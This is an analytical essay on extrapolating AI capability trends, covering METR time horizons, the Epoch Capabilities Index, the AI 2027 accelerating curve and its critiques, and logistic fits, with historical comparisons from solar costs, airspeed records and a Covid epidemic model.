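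| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | It stays constant |
| Two lines | one line for reasoning models, one for the rest | It may change once, with a jump in level |
| Line with at most one bend | the fit picks the date | It may change once |
| Line with a logarithmic term | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | It rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | It rises by the same amount each year |
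| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | It rises, at a rate that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Its rise speeds up exponentially |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | It becomes infinite at *t₀* |

For the ECI, Epoch first fits each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and predicts the scores of all later ones. It then adds the next model, refits the curves and predicts the remaining scores, repeating this until there are none left to predict. This method, called an expanding window, resembles real forecasting because each fit excludes the models whose scores are being predicted.

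Epoch had decided in advance to rank the curves by their typical error over the six months after each cutoff. It tested the ranking by rerunning the analysis with one model or a tenth of the data left out at a time. A curve counted among the best if it beat the winner in at least 5% of these reruns. So that a month with many releases would not look like fast progress, Epoch repeated the analysis with scores spread evenly over the days between releases.

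On three of the four measures, progress sped up compared with a single line from 2023 onwards. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit these three measures best. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single line fit best.

Two straight lines imply that the doubling time shortened once, for reasoning models, and then stayed constant. The quadratic and the curves below it in the table imply that the pace will keep rising. On any one measure, several of these accelerating curves predicted about as well as the two lines, so Epoch could not give a precise growth rate. The study is good evidence that the pace changed, but much weaker evidence about whether it is still changing.

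The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, which companies can easily train models to do. WeirdML V2 allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on such conditions. But it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch might have missed a change in its pace. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* raises the possibility that the ECI and the time horizon both sped up in 2024 because of a shared flaw in measurement. If so, they do not confirm each other.

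Hindsight also played a part, since Epoch chose its eight curves in 2026. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because OpenAI did not release the first one until September.

Even the date of the change is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress on the ECI became 90% faster in April 2024, while progress on the time horizon became 40% faster in October 2024. April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning models came out. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the ECI rose about 8 points a year before the change and 15 after it, but warns that scores from before 2023, which partly determine the earlier rate, are very uncertain.

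### The accelerating curve in AI 2027

The forecast behind AI 2027 gave about 45% of its weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T₀*, then *n* doublings take

t = T₀ · (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

Solving for *n* gives the horizon at time *t*, starting from *H₀*:

H(t) = H₀ · (1 − 0.1·t / T₀)^(−6.58)

The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take 29 months instead of the 45 they would take at a constant pace, and twenty take 39.5 months instead of 90. Under this formula, the horizon becomes infinite at 45 months.

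In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the computational physicist titotal pointed out that the date when the horizon becomes infinite depends only on *T₀* and the 10%. Even a starting horizon of one nanosecond would give the same date. Yet the forecasters had treated the 10% as certain and given little reason for it. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the past closely, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

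AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts that many curves fit the data. The group paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, one of which had made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months too early. Together, the corrections and improvements moved Eli Lifland's median in this model from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The group also argued that a lower starting horizon should go with a longer first doubling, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. This answers the nanosecond example but doesn't establish how long the first doubling should be.

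The authors kept the accelerating curve, and even thought they should have given it more weight. Their main argument was that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon by METR's definition. If such an AI ever arrives, the doubling time must shorten at some point before then. They also argued that long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so progress on those skills should help with all long tasks at once. They considered the recent speed-up weak evidence and did not rely on it.

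Neither argument shows when the doublings start to shorten. Lifland guessed that the effect becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months. When he estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at the consequences, he got a factor of about 0.93 for each doubling between hours and weeks, and 0.7 between weeks and years. The original model had used 0.9 throughout, and the next one used a median of 0.92. If the resources behind AI progress grow steadily, raising the factor from 0.9 to 0.92 means the horizon becomes infinite after 12.5 times the length of the first doubling instead of 10 times.

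The past year and a half of data would not have settled the dispute. After one year, the accelerating curve is only 21% above the trend with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months. By December 2026, twenty months after AI 2027 came out, the constant trend gives a time horizon of 5.4 hours at 80% success, and the accelerating curve gives 12 hours. Rough estimates from METR's November results range from less than four hours to about ten. They fit the constant trend better but are too uncertain to exclude the accelerating curve. They count against AI 2027's published forecast of 120 hours, which also assumed that AI would speed up AI research.

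A separate analysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes to METR's results up to December 2025: a straight line on a logarithmic scale, two accelerating curves and one that levels off. All four predicted the AI models' successes and failures about equally well. The author then estimated when AI would complete, 80% of the time, tasks that would take a person 125 working years, a level that AI Futures Project had linked to the full automation of coding. An even mix of the accelerating curves gave April 2031 on average, and the straight line gave a date about 1.7 years later. The curve that levels off almost never reached that level.

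A researcher writing for Redwood Research claims that super-exponential growth has already begun on large software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. In March 2026 he estimated that the 50% horizon on such tasks was between a month and several years. That is around 20 times METR's figure, and he had expected it to be four times. He reasons that an AI that keeps finding and fixing its own mistakes can finish a task of almost any length. But his estimate rests on a handful of demonstrations. A single high estimate also does not establish a growth rate, and the 20-fold gap could come from the choice of tasks.

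AI Futures Project has since relied less on the time horizon, partly because the forecast depends so heavily on the assumed curve. Its 2026 model also extrapolates AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers.

### Did the pace change again in 2026?

Opus 4.6 prompted much of the talk of a new acceleration because its horizon was more than twice that of Opus 4.5, released less than three months earlier. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cautioned that this was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. Opus 4.6 showed no such jump on the ECI, where it scored 155.0, no better than GPT-5.2 Pro two months earlier.

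The ECI's overall rate has also stayed much the same. It is 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024 and about 16 between GPT-4o in May 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. From December 2025 to June 2026 the record rose by 15 points a year, compared with 12.6 over the year before. Records scatter around the trend line by about 1.2 points, so a rate based on two records six months apart has a standard error of more than 3 points a year. The difference between 12.6 and 15 is well within that error.

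If five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, 14 to 16 points a year means a doubling every 114 to 130 days. That is close to METR's rate since 2023 and slower than its rate since 2024. These scores show no second acceleration in public models by June 2026, but they can't rule out a modest one. They also end before the period covered by METR's October assessment, which found faster progress at Anthropic. METR's own chart could not have helped much in the first half of the year, because its enlarged set of tasks was already nearly saturated, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

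### How many models it takes to confirm a break

Forecasters had a hint of the 2024 change within months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of METR's paper, said in its abstract that the seven-month trend "may have accelerated in 2024". But *METR Time Horizons* noted that the faster rate rested on only six data points.

By January 2026, when Ajeya Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon for the end of the year, the evidence was better but still ambiguous. On the old set of tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, which would grow to 20, 26 or 62 hours by 31 December at the doubling times measured since 2019, 2023 and 2024 respectively. The 40 hours reported in November is between the 2023 and 2024 projections. Nobody could know in January whether the fastest rate would hold, and *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow again in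 2026 or 2027. The data supported a forecast wide enough to include both 20 and 60 hours.

How long a forecaster has to wait depends on the size of the change, the scatter and how often new models appear. The table gives the number of new models needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It assumes the old line is known exactly and errors are independent. For the ECI, it uses the recent scatter of 1.2 points and the recent rate of one new record every 1.7 months. For the time horizon, it assumes one record every three months and a standard error of half a doubling. This standard error matches METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), which says the choice of tasks often leaves estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

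| Change of pace | New models needed if the date of the change is fixed in advance | New models needed if their own slope has to show it |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, from 14 to 28 points a year | 2 | 4 |
| ECI, from 14 to 21 points a year | 3 | 6 |
| ECI, from 14 to 17.5 points a year | 5 | 8 |
| Time horizon, doubling time from 131 to 89 days | 4 | 7 |

The numbers in the middle column are smaller because a forecaster who named the date beforehand can count every model's distance from the old line as evidence. Someone who noticed the change in the chart used the first surprising models to find it, so they need new ones to test it. Some of METR's errors affect all models alike and cancel out, which would reduce the numbers in the last row. But METR does not measure every model, and Metavert lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a time horizon.

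Seven record models at three-month intervals span a year and a half, about as long as the 19 months between the first reasoning models and Epoch's study. If the doubling time has fallen from 131 days to 89, a forecaster who keeps using 131 will be too low by a factor of four after eighteen months. Switching to 89 days at the first surprising model produces an overestimate by the same factor if the doubling time is still 131.

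## Can data show that a curve is about to flatten?

Doubling times of 89 and 131 days lead to very different forecasts, but both assume that the time horizon keeps growing exponentially. Nothing physical can keep doubling forever in a finite world, so any physical exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. This is a common objection to such forecasts, but it doesn't establish when growth will flatten. A time horizon could follow an S-curve and level off at 50 working hours or at 50 working years. If horizons double every four months, the second curve flattens more than three and a half years after the first.

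In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander collected cases in which forecasters expected a trend to flatten too early. For example, the United Nations kept predicting that birth rates would level off in countries where they were falling, but they kept falling. A well-known series of energy forecasts also predicted too early that the growth of solar power would level off. Because Alexander chose cases of this mistake, his collection can't show whether expecting flattening too early is more common than expecting it too late. It does show that knowing a trend must end doesn't help anyone predict when.

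### How far a logistic curve falls behind

The logistic curve, y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), starts out as the exponential E = L·e^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing the first by the second shows how visible an approaching ceiling would be:

y / E = 1 / (1 + e^(k(t − t₀))) = 1 − y/L

The logistic curve is therefore below the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling it is 10% lower, and at the inflection point it is half as high, or one doubling behind. Its current doubling time is the original one divided by 1 − y/L. The table assumes an original doubling time of four months.

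| Share of the ceiling reached | Doublings behind the exponential | Current doubling time | Distance from the inflection point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 4.04 months | 27 months before |
| 10% | 0.15 | 4.4 months | 13 months before |
| 25% | 0.4 | 5.3 months | 6 months before |
| 50% | 1 | 8 months | none |
| 90% | 3.3 | 40 months | 13 months after |

METR's measurements are far too coarse to reveal the early part of this slowdown. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings, while a model at the inflection point is only one doubling below the exponential. Even if each model's standard error were only half a doubling, a forecaster would have to average more than 40 models at 10% of the ceiling for the shortfall to be twice the standard error of the average. METR's whole series includes far fewer leading models than that.

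Adding tasks makes the measurements more precise, but not enough to show whether a curve is about to flatten. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, which is still 1.2 doublings above it. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out fifteen months later and was obviously much more capable.

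The forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate from the same data, so the start of flattening can be mistaken for a slightly slower exponential. A doubling time of 131 days would lengthen to 146 days when the curve reached 10% of its ceiling, which is well inside METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023.

### What three readings can tell

A logistic curve has three adjustable numbers, so three exact readings determine it completely, as *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, a forum post from 2021, observes. If the readings y₁, y₂ and y₃ come at equal intervals, the ceiling follows from

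1/L = (1/(y₁·y₃) − 1/y₂²) / (1/y₁ + 1/y₃ − 2/y₂)

Suppose the readings are 70, 205 and 574 minutes. The formula gives a ceiling of 5,740 minutes, or about 96 hours, so the last reading is exactly 10% of the ceiling. If the last reading were 10% lower, the formula would give a ceiling of 28 hours. If it were 5% higher, there would be no ceiling, because the growth rate would then be rising. METR's estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two.

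Even this example is generous, because it takes for granted that the curve is logistic. Cook, in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, which he wrote after seeing somebody extrapolate from the left tail alone, remarks that the world has no obligation to follow a simple mathematical model. Growth with a ceiling can take many forms:

dy/dt = k·y·(1 − g(y))

Here *g* is a damping term that starts near zero and reaches 1 at the ceiling L. The logistic curve has g = y/L. At a tenth of the ceiling, the doubling time has lengthened by only 1% if the damping is (y/L)² instead, and by 46% if it is the square root of y/L. Damping can also be absent at first and then set in suddenly. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* plots several such curves that start at the same height and slope but turn at widely different times and levels.

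More precise measurements would not show when a curve will flatten if later growth depends on different causes from early growth. For example, the first people to buy a new product are enthusiasts, and their purchases may not help predict when everyone else will stop buying. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) found that S-curves often fit past data impressively but tend to predict later data poorly unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it, when growth has already slowed.

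### An inflection point in June 2025

In February 2026 Ge and colleagues, of the University of Pennsylvania, argued that METR's own data might already show the slowdown. They fitted a logistic curve to the 50% time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

h = γ·σ(δ₁·d + δ₂)

Here *d* is a model's release date and *γ* is the ceiling. The estimated inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before publication. METR had also tried a curve of this kind and put the inflection point far in the future.

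Ge and colleagues compared several curves by their mean squared error. The square root of each figure is a typical error in minutes. Three of the curves come from a second model, which treats ability as the product of a base part and a reasoning part.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two parts, both logistic | 204 | 14 minutes |
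| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two parts, both flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two parts, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The logistic curve appears to fit much better than METR's exponential, but the comparison is biased towards it. The researchers chose the logistic curve to minimise squared errors in minutes, whereas METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so that equal percentage errors count equally. An error of 10% on a two-hour horizon is 12 minutes, while the same percentage error on GPT-2's two-second horizon is a fifth of a second. After squaring, the first error counts 13 million times as much as the second. Even estimating ten minutes for a model whose horizon is one minute adds less to the total than that 10% error on two hours. The newest models therefore determine nearly the whole logistic curve, and the exponential growth of the early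 years hardly affects it.

In the last row of the table, the two-part exponential's error is more than eight times that of METR's simple exponential. It should never do much worse, because it can reproduce the simple one by setting its reasoning part close to zero. Its error is so large because the researchers fitted it to models' successes and failures on individual tasks and then graded it on something else.

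The same kind of mismatch once produced the opposite conclusion. A forum writer fitted METR's data with a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date, and found a total error of 0.21, compared with 1.29 for an exponential. *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential model* showed that he had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms. When both were fitted to the horizons themselves, the exponential's error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The exponential's advantage was much larger when both were fitted to the logarithms, and the writer accepted the correction. An S-curve fitted the horizons themselves even more closely than the exponential, as one would expect from a formula with two more adjustable numbers.

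All these comparisons are in-sample, meaning that each curve is tested on the data used to fit it. Curves that do equally well on that test can still give different forecasts, as the four in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* did. The average forecast date for AI to complete month-long tasks half the time was November 2027 or January 2028 under the two accelerating curves, and September 2028 under the straight line.

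The fourth curve levels off at a ceiling on ability, which behaves like the logarithm of the time horizon. Ge and colleagues instead put the ceiling on the horizon in minutes. The choice matters because an inflection point depends on the scale. A logistic curve has no inflection point on a logarithmic scale, because its slope decreases from the beginning. Two people can therefore agree on every horizon and still disagree about whether progress has passed its inflection point.

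Ge and colleagues acknowledged many of these limits. They called their comparison unfair because the curves came from different methods, and they said that no one can rule out either continued growth or a plateau from the data alone. They considered continued exponential growth plausible and did not claim to offer a rigorous forecast. They wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile. But they also concluded that the increase "is not exponential", and the version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), so a reader could easily take away a firmer claim than their evidence supports.

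### The ceiling and the later measurements

A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The paper does not state its curve's ceiling, but a rough refit to METR's figures of the time gives about three and a half hours. METR had already published a longer horizon in December 2025, 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* gives an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, so that result alone could not refute the curve.

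METR then enlarged its set of tasks, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%. The same adjustment would put the ceiling at about 5.4 hours. On the enlarged set, Opus 4.5 was roughly at the ceiling, with a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in the month the paper appeared, although the low end of its interval was still just under 5.4. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in May. The 40 hours reported in November is more than seven times the adjusted ceiling, and no known error in METR's measurements is large enough to explain the difference.

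Alexander ranked this fit first in his collection of premature S-curves because the next model after the analysis was far above it. He treats the fit as a prediction of the likely course of progress, which is more than Ge and colleagues claimed. But later measurements confirm that the curve flattened too early.

He also asks people who are confident that AI will level off before some worrying point to explain why. He says they should either model what drives progress or, if they consider it a mystery, expect the trend to continue for about as long as it already has. People who are confident that growth will continue equally need to explain why, because one failed S-curve forecast is little evidence of how much further the trend will go.

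### Successive S-curves

The other model in the paper has a better explanation behind it. It gives a reasoning model's time horizon as

h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d))

Here *b* is the ability of the base model, which comes mostly from its size and training data, and *r* is the gain from training it to reason. Models without such training have no *r* term. Both *b* and *r* follow logistic curves. Ge and colleagues argued that base models were running out of easy improvements when reasoning models appeared in September 2024 and kept the overall trend going. They estimated that the inflection point was 21 November 2024 for *b* and 6 June 2026 for *r*.

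Until early July 2026, this two-part model's forecasts roughly matched METR's seven-month trend, which proved too slow. After that, the model's forecasts flattened, but according to the account that accompanied the 40-hour figure, horizons kept doubling about every 3.6 months. The model's dates have therefore also proved wrong, unless a further breakthrough drove the growth in 2026.

The paper also contains a theorem about what happens when several S-curves multiply one another. It considers *k* logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points:

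f(x) = σ(x − α)·σ(x − 2α)·…·σ(x − kα), with α at least 2

Before the first inflection point, *f* grows roughly as e^(kx), because all *k* parts are growing. As each part levels off, the growth rate falls by about 1, from *k* to *k* − 1 and so on. After the last inflection point, *f* stays between a quarter of its maximum and its maximum. If three parts each double every twelve months, their product doubles every four months at first, then every six, then every twelve, and finally stops growing.

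This shows how a series of ordinary, limited technologies can look like steady exponential growth for years. But the theorem can't establish that AI is near a plateau, because it assumes that every part has a ceiling and that no new part arrives. The theorem's simplified curve also slows at each step, whereas METR's horizon and the ECI both began growing faster in 2024. The fitted version accounts for this speed-up by adding reasoning as a new part partway through.

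Alexander accepts the same account. He uses the example of the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Each generation improved until it neared its limit, and then another replaced it. A curve fitted only to propeller aircraft would have levelled off far below the speeds later reached. Extending the overall trend would eventually have given speeds that were too high, because the record stopped rising at around 3,500 kilometres an hour. Alexander attributes that to a lack of economic and political will to build anything faster.

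The later measurements rule out a ceiling of a few hours, but not the idea that AI progress depends on a succession of breakthroughs. That idea is hard to refute because its supporters can explain any overshoot by adding another S-curve afterwards. To test it, somebody has to specify the curves and their limits in advance. Ge and colleagues did so for two curves, and left it to people who know the technology to judge whether to expect a third.

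### An epidemic with a known mechanism

Knowing the mechanism helps, but it may still not give a date. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, studied the first wave of Covid-19 in Spain with a model in which lockdown puts people out of the virus's reach. Let *β* be the rate of infection, *m* the rate at which infected people recover or die, *q* the rate at which people enter confinement and *p* the rate at which they leave it. While most people remain uninfected, the growth rate of infections starts at

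β − m

and moves towards

β·p/(p + q) − m

The epidemic peaks because of the lockdown only if the second expression is negative. Otherwise it grows more slowly until it runs out of people to infect.

Castro and colleagues' central estimates from the March data were *β* = 0.425, *m* = 0.021, *q* = 0.062 and *p* = 0.007 a day. At these values, the doubling time lengthens from 1.7 days to 31 days, but the lockdown alone never stops infections from growing. If *p*, the rate at which people leave confinement, were 0.003 a day instead of 0.007, infections would peak and decline. The two curves bend in much the same way early on, so the bend alone can't show that the epidemic is under control.

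Based on case numbers up to 29 March, the model gave only a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak. Its 95% range included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. Active cases peaked around 18 April. That doesn't make the forecast wrong, because an event with a 26% chance happens fairly often. Spain also closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended, which changed the process that had produced the data.

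To see whether poor data caused the uncertainty, Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with error-free artificial data generated by their own model. The range of possible futures still widened quickly, and more data did not always narrow it. For a simulated epidemic with no lockdown-induced peak, the fit gave such a peak only a 3% chance. Exact data therefore helped more with predicting whether growth would stop than with predicting how many people would be ill at a given time. Even after Spain's real peak, the estimated date at which confirmed cases would fall below 1,000 was uncertain by about three months.

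AI forecasters have less information to work with. They have no agreed equation for progress, their measurements contain large errors, and companies respond to slow progress by trying something else, much as the Spanish government responded to the case numbers.

### Telling a plateau from slower growth

The Spanish model also suggests that a slowdown in AI progress would be hard to interpret. If the time horizon's doubling time lengthened from four months to eight, the horizon could be at the inflection point of a logistic curve, halfway to its ceiling, or it could have switched to a slower exponential that would continue for years.

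The logistic curve and the slower exponential look alike at first. After a year, the logistic curve has risen by a factor of 1.8 and the exponential by 2.8. The difference is about two-thirds of a doubling, not much more than the standard error of half a doubling for a single model. After eighteen months, the factors are 1.9 and 4.8, a difference of 1.3 doublings, so a few careful measurements could distinguish the curves. Until then, a forecaster should give weight to both.

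A test that has become too easy can make progress appear to stop when it hasn't. A plot of only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored by METR's usual rule for cheating, would have suggested that progress had stopped for four months, because METR had too few long tasks to tell such models apart. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves can't settle whether a real plateau is near, because none of the curves has a ceiling.

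A ceiling is easier to establish from knowledge about the world than from the curve. An engineer, for example, can calculate roughly the top speed of a type of aircraft. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* recommends that forecasters who know the ceiling first draw the exponential up to it, then estimate how far the real curve will lag behind the exponential. Nobody has yet found a ceiling for the time horizon.

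## How long have trends in other technologies lasted?

AI has no known ceiling, but forecasters can look at what happened to trends in other technologies. The systematic studies mostly cover unit costs, such as the price of a tonne of a chemical or a watt of solar capacity, because those figures exist for many products. These studies measure how wrong a forecaster would have been if they had extended the trend.

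*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas for predicting the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data each. It fitted each formula to the data up to a given year, predicted the later costs, and repeated this with other cutoff years.

| Formula | What the cost depends on | How well it predicted |
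|---|---|---|
| Wright's law | All units produced so far | Best |
| Wright's law with a one-year delay | All units produced up to a year earlier | Much like Wright's law |
| Moore's law | Time alone | Almost as well as Wright's law |
| Goddard | Units produced each year | Worse over short periods |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Yearly and total production | Worse over long periods |
| Nordhaus | Time and total production | Fitted the past well but predicted poorly |

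Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip. Here it means that a cost falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, the cost falls by the same percentage each time total production doubles:

cost = A·x^(−w)

If total production *x* grows as e^(gt), the cost falls as e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law. Production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, so the two laws gave nearly the same forecasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that the two forecasts usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. The data therefore can't show what would happen to a trend if production stopped growing, and few of the 62 technologies had large drops in output.

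Forecast accuracy depended about ten times as much on the choice of technology as on the choice of formula. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, with a typical error of a factor of about five.

### How errors grow with the length of a forecast

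Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by the average trend plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. Suppose a forecaster averages the last *m* yearly changes and extends them *τ* years ahead. If the shocks have standard deviation *K*, the expected squared error is approximately

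K²·(τ + τ²/m)

The *τ* term comes from new shocks, which add up even if the forecaster knows the true trend. The *τ²/m* term comes from misjudging the trend, an error that grows with each year of the forecast. The two terms are equal when a forecast extends as far ahead as its data go back. A forecaster who relies only on METR's data since 2024 reaches that point within three years.

By 2013, for example, the price of solar modules had fallen by about 10% a year for 33 years, with yearly shocks of about 15%, to 82 cents a watt. Extending the trend to 2030 gives about 15 cents. In the formula, the new shocks contribute 17 and the uncertain trend contributes 8.8, so the typical error is a factor of 2.1. With only five years of data, the uncertain trend would have contributed 58.

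Farmer and Lafond tested the method with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks in one year tend to carry over into the next, and the mismatch disappeared when they allowed for this. The same correction raises the typical error for solar in 2030 to a factor of 2.8, leaving about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

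The forecasts had no clear bias over periods of up to eleven years. Over longer periods, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, though few of the series were long enough to test this.

Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, halving about every ten months, but its improvement in a given year typically differed from the average by nearly as much as the average itself. METR's time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, more than twice as fast as sequencing costs halved. The time horizon also isn't a measure of cost, so these studies are only loose evidence about how reliably it can be extrapolated.

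### The trends that the studies leave out

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies but dropped 13 because their costs had not clearly fallen. These included nuclear electricity, crude oil, corn and cane sugar. They judged this from each technology's whole record, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. Someone choosing from all 66 at random would have a one-in-five chance of picking one with no clear improvement. Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results did not depend on which data they included, but those results are for technologies that improve.

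Nuclear and solar power both came into use in the late 1950s, and nobody could have told from their first few years which would get cheaper. The price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, while the cost of nuclear electricity roughly doubled or tripled. For several decades, experts underestimated American nuclear costs by a factor of about three. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made a similar mistake about hydrogen and carbon capture.

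Nagy and colleagues included only technologies with at least ten consecutive years of data on both cost and output, so a product that stopped improving and disappeared after five years would have been excluded. People who collect data on AI also have more reason to keep updating a chart that is still rising than one that stopped rising early.

Many of the data series also ended before the trend did. Farmer and Lafond's data on chemicals, for example, stop around 1972 because they come from a book published that year. The studies therefore show how well extrapolation worked during the years the data cover, but not how long a typical trend lasts.

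### Solar power and birth rates

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, underestimated the growth of solar power for many years. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the IEA raised its starting point each year to match the latest installations, then assumed that yearly installations would stay at about that level, so that total capacity would grow linearly. In one outlook, the IEA projected about 50 gigawatts of new capacity a year, with growth levelling off in 2017, according to Business Insider. The best-known chart of the projections is by Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, who found that they had been too low every year since 2002, Business Insider reports. He updated the chart after the next outlooks, and pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that the projections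 were still too low.

The IEA's forecasts were reasonable in general. A review of its outlooks from 1993 to 2022, summarised by pv magazine, found that its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate. The agency eventually made large corrections to its renewables forecasts. Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* reports that its forecast of the renewable capacity the world would add between 2022 and 2026 rose from 1,092 gigawatts to about 1,920 in two years. These figures include wind and other sources as well as solar.

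Falling costs helped sustain the growth, because cheaper panels attracted more buyers and larger production made panels cheaper again. Government support mattered too. The IEA projections in Hoekstra's chart were based on policies that governments had already adopted or announced, so they were not purely forecasts of how much solar power the world would build. The fall in costs was easier to foresee than the policies, because costs had fallen for decades, apart from a few years in the 2000s when material prices rose.

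Even forecasts that extend past cost trends can underestimate how far solar costs will fall. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares a statistical model's forecasts with actual investment costs in selected countries, and the solar forecasts were too high in all of them.

The IEA still expects slower progress, and its earlier errors don't prove this forecast wrong. According to PV Tech's *Economic and demographic trends to create opportunities for solar*, the agency says the cost of solar electricity has fallen 90% since 2010 and expects it to fall another 40% between 2024 and 2035. If the 90% fall took until 2024, costs fell by about 15% a year, and the IEA now expects them to fall by less than 5% a year.

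The United Nations made a similar mistake outside technology when it kept projecting that falling birth rates would level off. Astral Codex Ten notes that the rate may have levelled off in South Korea, while it was still falling in Colombia and Chile. Birth rates can't fall below zero, but they are too far above it for that limit to show when the decline will end. A country may need more births to keep its population steady, but that gives couples little reason to have more children. Forecasters could have foreseen continued decline as a serious possibility, though its causes are too complex for anyone to have been sure of it.

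### Airspeed and processor clock speeds

Forecasts based on past airspeed records would have been too slow at some times and too fast at others. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, which relies on unverified data from Wikipedia, finds that the record rose by an average of 16 miles per hour a year from 1903 until just before 1956. On 10 March 1956, the British Fairey Delta 2 reached 1,132 mph, beating the old record by 37%, according to The Engineer. At the old rate, that increase would have taken 19 years. From then until 1965, the record rose by about 129 mph a year.

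Extending the early trend in airspeed records from 1955 would have given about 990 mph for 1965, less than half the actual record of about 2,100 mph. Extending the faster trend from 1965 would have given about 3,500 mph for 1976 and 10,000 mph for 2026. The record stopped at about 2,200 mph, and the SR-71 spy plane still holds it for crewed jets, according to Wikipedia's *List of flight airspeed records*.

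Rockets flew much faster, so no general limit on speed ended the trend. Engineers could have calculated the limit of jet engines, but it was harder to predict that nobody would pay for a crewed aircraft with better propulsion. The 1956 jump was also hard to foresee. The Engineer reports that Fairey pursued the record without the support of the British supply ministry or Rolls-Royce.

One trend can end while a closely related one continues, as happened with processors' clock speeds and the number of transistors per chip. Shrinking transistors had long increased both, while also reducing power consumption. Intel's 8086 processor ran at 5 megahertz in 1978, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, so clock speeds had doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, processors would have passed 600 gigahertz by 2024, but the fastest desktop processors that year ran at about 6 gigahertz.

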